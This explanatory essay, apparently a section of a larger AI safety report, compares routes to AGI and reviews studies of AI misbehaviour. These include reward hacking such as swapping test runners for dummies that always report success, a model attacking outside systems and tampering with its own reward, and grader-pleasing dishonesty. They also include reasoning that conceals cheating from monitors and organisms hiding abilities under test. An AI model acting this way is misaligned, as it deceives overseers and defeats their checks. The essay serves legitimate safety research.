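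Mapping brains is getting cheaper. Reconstructing each neuron cost about $16,500 for the original map of the roundworm *C. elegans* and about $100 in recent projects on zebrafish larvae. The summary projects around $1 by 2030. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at that price one map would cost tens of billions of dollars. The largest human sample imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and people have fully checked the reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

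Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them, because it has to happen while the animal is alive. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and the best result for the roundworm is about half of its 302. Zanichelli and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to mapping a mammal's brain, since the tissue can be preserved and mapped later, but they don't expect complete recordings in the foreseeable future. They propose learning the rules by which structure determines function in worms, flies and fish, where researchers can measure both, and using those rules to fill in what they can't measure in larger brains.

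If this works, the builders of the first human emulation would measure the brain's wiring but infer most of the settings for its cells. They could check whether the emulation spoke sensibly and recognised its family, but it would be much harder to check whether it had the same temper as the original person, or the same reluctance to hurt people.

### Why an imitation may come before a copy

Bostrom expected emulation research to lead to neuromorphic AI first. This is plausible because neuromorphic AI needs only the general methods by which brains learn, which may be fairly simple, whereas an emulation needs the details of one brain, including the synapses that store the person's memories and habits.

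Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the human genome and the cortex repeats roughly the same unit about 100 million times. He expects that once researchers understand the outline, they could quickly fill in the rest from some 100,000 existing papers.

Emulation research could help them find that outline. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the report's announcement in January 2026, presents emulations as a way to study how neural activity gives rise to thought and disease. Researchers doing this work are looking for general principles, which AI developers could use without waiting for a complete copy. Many developers are already trying to borrow from the brain, and Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) survey attempts to use its sparse signalling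 and changeable connections in AI. One of the unsolved problems they list is how to let a network keep learning throughout its life without overwriting what it already knows, which brains manage fairly well.

An AGI modelled on the brain can leave out the details that would have made a copy of the brain predictable. This is part of why Bostrom thought neuromorphic AI would be a worse outcome than a copy. But Zanichelli and colleagues mention that some people expect an AI with an architecture like ours to be easier to align with human values. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on which parts of the brain's architecture produce those values.

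### Byrnes's account of brain-like AGI

Byrnes uses **brain-like AGI** to mean a system that can do what people do, such as invent a new science or run a large project, by using the same algorithmic tricks. It wouldn't need simulated neural spikes or human desires. He first set out the idea in a series of posts on the neuroscience. *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!* (2026) announced a revision of the series, but its abstract is unchanged and still describes using such a system safely as an open technical problem.

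Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The **learning subsystem**, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The **steering subsystem**, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives and reflexes that evolution built in. The steering subsystem makes food rewarding to a hungry person and pain unpleasant, while the learning subsystem learns how to get the food and avoid the pain.

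Together they carry out what Byrnes calls actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning:

1. A world model predicts what will happen, and improves when its predictions turn out wrong.
2. An actor proposes something to do or think.
3. A critic estimates how much reward the proposal will lead to. If the estimate is low, the system considers something else.
4. Once the system has acted, the steering subsystem supplies the actual reward, and the critic corrects its estimate.

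A standard rule for the last step is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + estimate for what comes next − old estimate)

Suppose a child expects a new food to be worth 2 and it turns out to be worth 5, with no further reward to follow. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 2 + 0.1 × (5 + 0 − 2) = 2.3. The child now likes the idea of the food a little more and will use the new estimate when planning.

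In an AGI of this kind, programmers would write the reward function, which would do the job of the brain's steering subsystem. The AGI would keep changing its weights as it worked, unlike today's language models. Byrnes thinks the existing system most similar to it in terms of safety is MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of the game it is playing.

### Why a friendly language model might mislead us

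Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the behaviour of today's language models shouldn't reassure us about brain-like AGI, because the two kinds of system get their behaviour in different ways. He accepts that today's models mostly seem nice, and that this probably isn't an act.

Pretraining directly turns what a model observes into what it does. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the network becomes more likely to write "a" in that context. People, by contrast, imitate when something makes them want to. You might take up skateboarding because someone you admire does it, or avoid it because someone you despise does. If you see a stranger queue for ice cream, you learn that the queue leads to ice cream, but you join it only if you want some. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would learn about human kindness in the same detached way, as a fact about how humans behave.

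Byrnes uses invented figures to illustrate how much of language models' ability comes from imitation. A model's chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human ratings, and 30% after training on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining then supplies 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, or about 95% of the improvement, though Byrnes gives the figure as 99%. This is an odd measure, because almost any coherent sentence is astronomically unlikely before training, so pretraining accounts for most of the improvement just by teaching the model to write. The figures don't measure how strongly later training affects the model's choice between a well-written honest answer and a well-written dishonest one.

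His argument about niceness is stronger. Suppose a system behaves well. Either it cares about people, or it is pretending until it gets a chance to do something else. By the ordinary rules of probability,

odds that it cares, after watching = odds before × (chance of good behaviour if it cares ÷ chance of good behaviour if it is pretending)

A system that competently pretends to care behaves just as well as one that does care. Good behaviour is about equally likely from either, so observing it hardly changes the odds that a system cares, and any confidence we have must come from what we believed beforehand. Byrnes thinks the starting odds are good for a language model, because it imitates human writing, in which kind behaviour is usually sincere. Training on human ratings removes rudeness and incoherence but leaves the odds about the same. Training on completed tasks makes them worse, because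 it rewards success by any means. He thinks the starting odds are terrible for a system that never imitated people.

He also worries about the reward function. A language model has learned what people usually mean by a request, but a reward function is code that the computer applies exactly as written. If it rewards passing a set of tests, the system might replace the tests with a line that always reports success. Penalising bad behaviour doesn't fully solve this, because the system can avoid the penalty either by behaving well or by not getting caught.

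Continual learning makes the system harder to check. It might have good intentions when developers test it and different ones after months of new ideas. If the system had spent six months building a company, a weaker AI supervising it couldn't judge a single decision without learning most of what the system had learned.

Developers might not have long to study it either. Byrnes guesses that training a human-level version would take about the computing power of one gaming graphics card. He expects the gap between a system that seems irrelevant to AGI and a superintelligence to be two years at most, and possibly no time at all.

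Byrnes doesn't think the problem is hopeless. Most people do have compassion, and he estimates that the genome builds it into the brain's reward function with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. He says nobody yet knows what code to write, but if researchers could find out what those lines are, programmers might be able to write something similar.

### Replies to Byrnes

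Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied to both posts. He expects weaker versions of any new method to come first, and developers to combine them with language models. Even if human brains don't learn by direct imitation, developers could add it to a brain-like system if that gave them better results sooner. He accepts that aligning a program like MuZero can be very different from aligning a language model. But he thinks many safety techniques would carry over, including interpretability (the study of what happens inside a network) and training on human ratings.

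If Greenblatt is right about this mixing, the first brain-like AGI will have absorbed a lot of human text, and Byrnes can't assume that the starting odds are terrible. Byrnes replies that imitation would add little beyond what language models can already do, so the new abilities would have to come from reinforcement learning. He likewise expects that if language models ever become AGI, it will be through more reinforcement learning and continual learning, which would weaken the reasons for their present niceness.

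Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagree about how quickly brain-like AGI would go from human level to well beyond it. Byrnes compares it with AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, and getting it well beyond that took little more. Greenblatt estimates that going well beyond human level would take 30 to 300 times more computation, and notes that Go and chess programs took many years to go from weak human play to the best. If Greenblatt is right, people would have more time to study the actual system instead of systems only distantly related to it.

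Byrnes added a note to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026 responding to the common view that AI improves through a long series of small advances. He argues that, to the extent that this is true of language models, it is because they depend so heavily on data and computation, and that brain-like AGI would not depend on them so heavily.

Another reply is that changes of design rarely make much difference. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* noted that several newer kinds of network perform about as well as transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that they share a bottleneck. But these networks learn from the same kind of text as transformers, with the same objective. Byrnes is describing a system that differs in both what it learns from and what it is rewarded for, so the comparison is weak evidence about his case.

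The blogger Scott Alexander argues more broadly in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning. If language models stop improving, he expects the big laboratories to try other ideas they already have and continue from there. Byrnes agrees that brain-like AGI would be a form of machine learning, but thinks the category is too broad to predict from it what such a system would want.

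The record on behaviour so far is mixed. Byrnes expected training on completed tasks to make models lie and cheat more. GPT-6 Astra was trained with reinforcement learning, yet it was flagged for serious misbehaviour less often than its predecessor in OpenAI's simulation. A model that had learned not to get caught would also be flagged less often, so we can't tell from this result whether Byrnes was right. But it is evidence against the rule that more capable models always behave worse.

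### Inherited motives and designed ones

An emulation would copy both of Byrnes's subsystems, so it would have the person's knowledge and the drives that shaped that knowledge. A brain-like AGI would share only the brain's method of learning.

The way a brain learns doesn't determine its motives, as differences between people already show. Byrnes cites psychopaths, who can understand what others feel without caring about it. He describes psychologists who tried to teach them empathy and only made them better at faking it. A faithful emulation of a psychopath would be fairly predictable, and dangerous. A brain-like AGI without social drives might treat people similarly, but it could also have goals that no human has ever had, and it would have no human past to look up.

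| | Faithful emulation | Brain-like AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of its motives | The person copied | The reward function, and what the system learns from it |
| Best evidence before it exists | How the person has behaved | The reward function, and experiments on simpler systems that learn in the same way |
| What would make predictions fail | Copying errors, extreme speed, editing | Loopholes in the reward, and changes as it goes on learning |
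| Relevance of friendly language models | Slight, since we can study the person directly | Slight if it never imitates people, greater if developers mix in human text |

The two cases could also merge. The hypothalamus relies heavily on hormones and neuropeptides, which today's brain models leave out. An early emulation might therefore have a fairly accurate cortex but a poor copy of the parts that supply its drives. It could keep the person's memories and way of speaking, and convince their friends that it was the same person, while wanting different things. If its developers then wrote their own reward signals to replace the missing drives, they would have a brain-like AGI with that person's memories.

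## Would an AGI trained on experience behave differently from one trained on human text?

Today's language models get some of their behaviour from human text and some from rewards that developers design. Developers can shift this balance a long way without changing the network's architecture. If they shifted it far enough towards reward, some of what researchers have learned about current models might not apply to the new ones.

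### How predicting text produces a character

A network that predicts human text has to predict how people behave. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. Given the opening, the pretrained network behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. To do that, the network needed some representation of what David wanted and of how ambitious people behave. The same network can continue a politician's speech or a quarrel on a web forum, so it has learned many characters, which the paper calls personas.

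To turn this network into a product, developers format text as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and have the network write the Assistant's lines. Later training refines the Assistant's character. According to the **persona selection model**, that character's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic say the idea is not original to them.

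The strictest version of this account treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is:

new weight of a character ∝ old weight × chance that this character would give the trained response

Suppose developers train the network on an answer in which the Assistant adds a security flaw to a program without being asked. With invented figures, the weights change like this:

| Character | Weight before | Chance of adding the flaw | Weight after |
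|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and honest | 90% | 1% | about 26% |
| Careless | 8% | 20% | about 46% |
| Malicious | 2% | 50% | about 29% |

The malicious character is now 14 times as likely as before, and malicious people do other things besides writing bad code. On this account, training on insecure code could therefore change behaviour unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues found this effect, called **emergent misalignment**, in 2025, when models they had trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people. The effect largely disappears if the user's request in the training example explicitly asks for insecure code. In the formula, all three characters would then comply about equally often, so their weights would barely change. Developers use this remedy, which is called inoculation prompting.

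Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the networks. In versions of GPT-4o with emergent misalignment, researchers found increased activity in an internal pattern that also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Turning the pattern up or down made the misbehaviour stronger or weaker. In a different kind of test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using a phrase about hiding a secret goal. The model continued by writing that the goal was to make paperclips, a stock example in writing about dangerous AI that Anthropic's training is unlikely to have rewarded.

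In the most relevant experiment, as Marks and colleagues report it, Tice and colleagues (2026) increased the share of pretraining text that describes AI behaving badly, and the finished assistant behaved worse. Adding more descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. At least part of an assistant's conduct therefore comes from its pretraining text, and a system trained without text would lack that part.

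### Where the persona account might fail

Assistants also do things that no human character would do, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9 while solving much harder problems correctly. Marks and colleagues compare this to an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water and so can't write a character who does. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes the account hard to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could count as a poor performance of a normal character.

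They are less sure whether the character is the only part of the system that pursues goals. In one experiment, a user's message offers a pleasant task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails, and stops before giving the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, it favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained network usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant character wasn't supposed to be speaking, because the text was the user's. Its preferences may have influenced the network's other predictions, or the network may have acquired preferences of its own.

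A network could mislead people without playing a dishonest character. Marks and colleagues imagine one that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, but the network still withholds information it contains, and a tool that looked for signs of lying inside the network might not detect this.

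Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the persona account may have worked well so far. Later training may mostly draw out abilities the network already has, and playing a character may be the easiest way to do well in training that consists largely of conversations. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments with small networks that solve puzzles by choosing sequences of moves. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves. On harder ones, it more often brought out correct moves that had been absent before, but also more often reinforced wrong ones. So reinforcement learning can add new behavior, which isn't always what the developers wanted.

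Marks and colleagues expect the first reason to weaken as developers do more reinforcement learning. The second might weaken too if developers trained a system on tasks that resemble nothing in human writing, such as running machinery in hundreds of factories at once. The persona account seemed to them to predict behaviour as well at the end of 2025 as at the start, although developers greatly expanded post-training that year. But they think it could plausibly become much less useful.

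### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want developers to move much further from training on human text toward training on experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating humans can make a system competent at many things but probably not superhuman in most important fields, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data. They expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

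The main example in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks proofs.

The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would differ from a typical chatbot in four ways.

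- **They learn in one long stream.** A health agent could follow a user's sleep and exercise for months and keep adapting, where a chatbot carries little or nothing from one conversation to the next.
- **They act on the world directly,** through computers, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as conversation.
- **Their rewards come from consequences.** Instead of asking an expert whether a cake recipe looks good, developers would ask the person who ate the cake.
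- **They need not reason in human language.** Silver and Sutton think it very unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and expect agents to discover better ones.

An agent that maximised a single measurement, such as profit or heart rate, would be hard to direct and could be dangerous. Silver and Sutton suggest using a second neural network to turn the user's request into a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. Learning would then take place on two levels:

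agent: choose actions that maximise reward(measurements, settings)

reward network: adjust the settings to maximise the user's reported satisfaction

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that people could use feedback about their satisfaction to correct a bad reward before it did much harm. If an agent began making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward. The paper compares this to how people adjust the targets they set for each other, and accepts that it offers no guarantee. One weakness is that the agent can also influence the user's satisfaction. An agent that persuaded its user that all was well would score as highly as one that made things go well, unless the user noticed the difference.

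Silver and Sutton have a good argument for grounding beliefs in experience. An agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and it could have learned better only by making predictions and testing them. But this doesn't work as well for values, because no measurement of the world obviously shows that cruelty is wrong in the way an experiment can show that a theory of motion is wrong. An agent that moved beyond its human training data could lose only the errors in that data or lose the decency too, depending on what its reward measured.

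"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, acknowledges that agents trained on their own experience would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret. The paper also describes some advantages. An agent that keeps learning could notice that it is causing distress and change its behavior, whereas a system with fixed weights could keep behaving badly as circumstances changed. Physical experiments also take time, which might slow self-improvement.

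### LeCun's planner

Yann LeCun would change the architecture as well as the training. In a position paper from 2022, he put a world model at the centre of a complete design, in which the system acts by planning:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is higher for worse states.
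5. The actor changes the sequence to reduce the total, carries out the first step or steps, and plans again.

The quantity it minimises is

total cost = cost(predicted state 1) + cost(predicted state 2) + …

The cost module has two parts. Designers fix the first, which LeCun calls the intrinsic cost and compares to built-in feelings such as pain and hunger. The second learns to estimate future intrinsic cost, so the planner doesn't have to look ahead indefinitely.

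Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot carrying coffee loses 1 point for each second it takes and 50 points for a spill. Walking fast takes two seconds with a 10% chance of a spill, so the expected penalty is 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7. Walking slowly takes five seconds with a 1% chance of a spill, so the expected penalty is 5 + 0.01 × 50 = 5.5, and the robot walks slowly. If the designers had forgotten to penalize spills, it would have walked fast, even though its world model predicted spills just as well.

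A cost is a reward with the sign reversed, so this is mathematically close to reinforcement learning with a learned model. It differs more from a language model, because what the robot knows about kind people would affect its behaviour only through the cost. Byrnes points out the same difference for brain-like AGI.

| System | What would fix its goals | Findings about language models that might no longer apply |
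|---|---|---|
| Assistant trained mostly on text | The character that later training selects | None, as long as the balance of training stays similar |
| Silver and Sutton's agent | The reward, the feedback that adjusts it, and what the agent learns from both | Evidence that friendly behaviour comes from human characters; monitoring by reading the model's reasoning; tests that assume fixed weights |
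| LeCun's planner | The intrinsic cost, and errors in the trainable part | All of the above for a system trained without human text, plus the effects of training on an unrelated bad example, if these work through characters |

The table shows the extreme cases. Silver and Sutton write that agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, which leaves room for human text at the start, and they think today's technology is a good enough foundation. A planner could also use a pretrained language model as part of its world model. The first systems of either kind would probably contain some human characters. We would need to know how much influence those characters still had after a lot of training on reward.

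### Instrumental goals during training

Researchers can study a small version of this change by testing one language model at several points in its training. He et al. (2025) built a benchmark to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its 76 scenarios involve actions such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour.

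Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on this benchmark. The first version had learned from example answers, a form of imitation. The second had also trained on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The other 14 came from successive stages of reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. GPT-4o judged whether each response showed the behaviour being tested.

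| Stage of training | Responses that showed instrumental behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 25.0% | 16–36% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% | 28–49% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34–58% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13–32% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5–20% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe this as a rise early in reinforcement learning followed by a fall. The fall is clearer than the rise, because most of the increase had already happened before reinforcement learning began and the peak at step 200 is only six scenarios higher than the next version they tested. A larger model from the same family also ended lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5% after imitation, though they didn't test the versions in between.

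This is evidence against the idea that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. The rewards may explain why. A model rewarded for getting sums right has little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. If Silver and Sutton trained an agent for months on a company's profits, it would have much more reason to do so.

The measurements also have problems. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69% of responses on average, and on 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length, so some later responses could have ended before they reached a decision, which would lower the score. The model also only had to write about what it would do, so a lower score could mean that it had become less inclined to deceive people, or only less likely to write down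 deceptive reasoning.

### Learning what the grader wants

A model could also learn to give whatever answer it expects to score well. Like the pretended kindness that worries Byrnes, this looks the same as good intentions whenever the grader rewards the right behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found a way to tell reward-seeking from good intentions.

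They took two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles and papers. In one set, the grader rewards some feature of the answer, such as a particular style of code, and another authority wants the opposite. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped. Then they compared how often each copy produced the feature:

grader gap = rate when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

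The researchers avoided putting the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models often recognise that as a test. To check the method, they trained three models, one to please a user, one to please a grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

Højmark and colleagues applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. During reinforcement learning, the models increasingly followed the grader on coding style. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, so the models hadn't simply become more suggestible.

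The same happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but the task then turns out to be impossible without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

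The late version was more honest than the early one when it had learned that the grader wanted honesty, and far less honest when it had learned the opposite. A safety test that made honesty look like the answer the grader wanted would have rated the late version as an improvement. This could apply to the OLMo results too. If later versions were better at guessing that an examiner wanted harmless answers, their scores would fall whether or not their inclinations had changed.

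These figures don't describe the released o3, which had further training, and the trend was stronger on some coding tests than others. But another OpenAI experiment supports the same conclusion. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a model gave increasing weight to hints about reward relative to direct instructions as reinforcement learning continued. It often chose the misaligned action even after correctly identifying that it was being tested for alignment, which didn't fit its developers' initial guess that it was trying to work out whether it was being tested.

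A summary of the study *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The late version of o3 answered 4. It is hard to think of a human character who would do this, except perhaps a nervous student, and what training rewarded explains the behaviour more directly.

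### When cheating spreads

The persona account predicts that a model that learns to cheat during training may become worse in other ways, because cheating is evidence of bad character. Anthropic reported such an effect in November 2025. Its models learned to exploit flaws in the programming tasks the company uses for training, which is known as reward hacking, and then showed wider misalignment in unrelated tests, such as sabotaging work and cooperating with malicious users.

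In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with two OLMo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, all of which anyone can download. They gave them programming tasks made vulnerable to three known cheats. The models learned about the cheats either from the prompt or from some 70,000 invented documents, as in Anthropic's study. In most settings they learned to cheat, but wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One of the worst models misbehaved in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests, mostly because it framed a colleague 65% of the time in one of them.

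Golechha and colleagues also found that training on the documents increased misalignment in two of the four models before any reinforcement learning. So some of the effect may come from training on text about cheating rather than from the cheating itself.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov removed the documents altogether. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b on a wide range of flawed programming tasks and left the models to discover the cheats, which both did. Some solutions replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating. The cheating spread to some new tasks, especially ones that resembled the training tasks, but scores on six tests of wider misalignment stayed close to zero.

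The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both became broadly misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them to imitate bad examples. They also told the models during training that cheating was evil and that they must never do it. On the persona account, a model that cheats after such a warning should look like an especially bad character. Cheating dropped briefly, then rose again, but the models still didn't become worse in other ways. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a collection of tricks rather than a new personality, though they warn that their training may have been too short or too limited to programming.

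This suggests that imitation and reward can teach the same act with different consequences. A model that learns to cheat from text also learns what text associates with cheating, while a model that learns to cheat from reward may learn only that cheating works. But a larger experiment at Anthropic found that the narrower lesson isn't necessarily safer. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model about the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's training environments that they knew to be exploitable.

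In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked outside systems to get the answers, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. When there was no clear grader, or misbehaving would earn no reward, the trained model appeared aligned. Qi and colleagues found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current task.

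| Study | Models | How they learned to cheat | Wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | Claude | Prompts or documents, then reinforcement learning | Consistent across tests |
| Golechha and colleagues | OLMo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompts or documents, then reinforcement learning | Inconsistent, and mostly on one or two tests |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS-120b | Reinforcement learning alone | Almost none |
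| Qi and colleagues | A model about the size of Claude Opus | Large-scale reinforcement learning | Severe in pursuit of reward, none found elsewhere |

The studies differ in too many ways for us to attribute the pattern to any one cause. Still, the last model is hard to describe as a single character, good or bad. It seems to have kept acting as the friendly Assistant in most situations but learned to behave differently when its work is scored. Ordinary alignment tests mostly missed this. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of the severe misbehaviour behind its real security incidents in 2026, and it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

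### Reasoning that stops being informative

Developers can often catch a language model cheating by reading the reasoning it writes before it acts. This works because the model learned to reason by imitating people who explain themselves. Silver and Sutton expect that AI trained on experience will no longer think in human language. Even if its reasoning still looked like ordinary English, it could become uninformative.

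Golechha and colleagues came across one way this can happen. Developers often add a penalty to reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to how it wrote before:

training objective = reward − β × distance from the original model

The distance measures how much training has changed the model's probabilities for each token, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. With β at 0, the larger OLMo model tended to mention the cheat in its reasoning. With β at 0.02, it still learned to cheat, but it more often wrote as though it were solving the problem honestly. The penalty may have kept the model's explanations sounding human even as the reward changed its answers.

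That model also did less harm in other tests, so someone who looked only at the misalignment scores would have preferred it, even though its reasoning was less honest.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap in o3. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two versions they examined reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of cases but acted to get a high score from it in 39–42%. In at least 7% of cases, then, the model did this without writing anything about the grader.

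### A change of route between one model and the next

The early and late versions of o3 have the same architecture and came from the same pretraining. On the three questions that identify a route, their designs have the same source, but they differ in how much they have learned from experience and reward. That difference was enough to widen the gap in the honesty test from 16 points to 78.

Developers have reasons to keep moving towards training on experience. Genewein and colleagues note that high-quality human data may run out and that data from a system's own interactions could replace it. But other influences could make imitation more important. Each generation of assistants leaves transcripts and commentary on the internet, and Marks and colleagues suggest that later models may form a stronger idea of what an AI assistant is like from these. Developers can also add stories about well-behaved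 AI to the training text. The share of behaviour that comes from imitation could therefore rise or fall from one model to the next.

We can already ask whether old findings still hold, before anyone builds LeCun's planner or a brain-like AGI. A company that gives last year's pretrained network ten times as much reinforcement learning has changed two of the three things that define a route, even if it sells the result under the same name. Safety results from last year's model may not apply to the new one, and testing versions saved throughout the training run would show where they stopped applying.

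## Do findings about one kind of system carry over to another?

Changing how a language model is trained can change its behaviour even when its architecture stays the same. Yet some behaviour recurs in systems with different architectures and training methods. The best-documented example is **specification gaming**, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. The reward hacking described in the previous section is one form of it.

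### Loopholes found by evolution, in games and in code

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who breed programs and simulated creatures by artificial evolution. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims wanted creatures that could move across land. He scored each one by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and bred from the highest scorers. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and gained speed by falling over, which was easier than walking. Some added a somersault to go further. To stop this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

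Another system, GenProg, evolved repairs for faulty software, and the candidates that passed the most tests had the most offspring. When researchers gave it a broken sorting program, their tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In a different experiment, one candidate deleted the files that held the correct answers, and every candidate then got a perfect score.

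In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues designed the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games for studying this problem in reinforcement learning. The agent earns a visible reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers wanted. In one game, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but stepping on a certain square makes every tomato look watered. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of these games to language models. In the tomato game, GPT-5-mini averaged a visible reward of 13.26 but a hidden score of 3.41, which suggests that it was exploiting that square.

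They then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, by reinforcement learning on the visible reward, which widened the gap between the two scores. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one.

Today's coding models do something similar with real software. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave them hard programming problems and carefully kept the answers out of the environment. Nearly every model looked for the answers anyway. Models searched the project's history for the official fix, then inspected the history's underlying storage, and finally looked through the rest of the disk for hidden tests or a newer copy of the program. Gui attributes this to training environments that leaked their answers, where searching for the solution would have been a quick way to earn the reward.

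Sims's creatures had never read anything, so human text can't explain all of this behaviour. What the cases share is an imperfect score and a search strong enough to find the imperfection. A simple model shows why the strength of the search matters. If a fraction *p* of all possible solutions exploit a loophole, and a search tries *n* of them at random, then

chance of finding a loophole = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

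If one solution in 10,000 is a cheat, a random search that tries 100 solutions has about a 1% chance of finding one, while a search that tries 100,000 is almost certain to. Real training methods move towards whatever scores well rather than searching at random, so they may find a cheat much sooner.

We should therefore expect specification gaming on any route where an imperfect score determines which systems survive or how they change. Building a faithful brain emulation doesn't require such a score, but developers would reintroduce the problem if they edited a thousand copies and kept the one that did best on a test.

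### The same behaviour with another cause

Lehman and colleagues also describe digital organisms that evolved to hide their abilities. The biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever one mutated, he measured it in a separate test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually began to rise again. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received the test's inputs, but to replicate quickly everywhere else.

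A language model might underperform on a test because it has worked out what its developers will do with the result. Ofria's organisms underperformed without any such understanding, because selection had removed the ones that performed well in the test. So on many routes to AGI we can expect tests to select for systems that pass them, but we can't assume that every such system is deceiving us in the way a person would.

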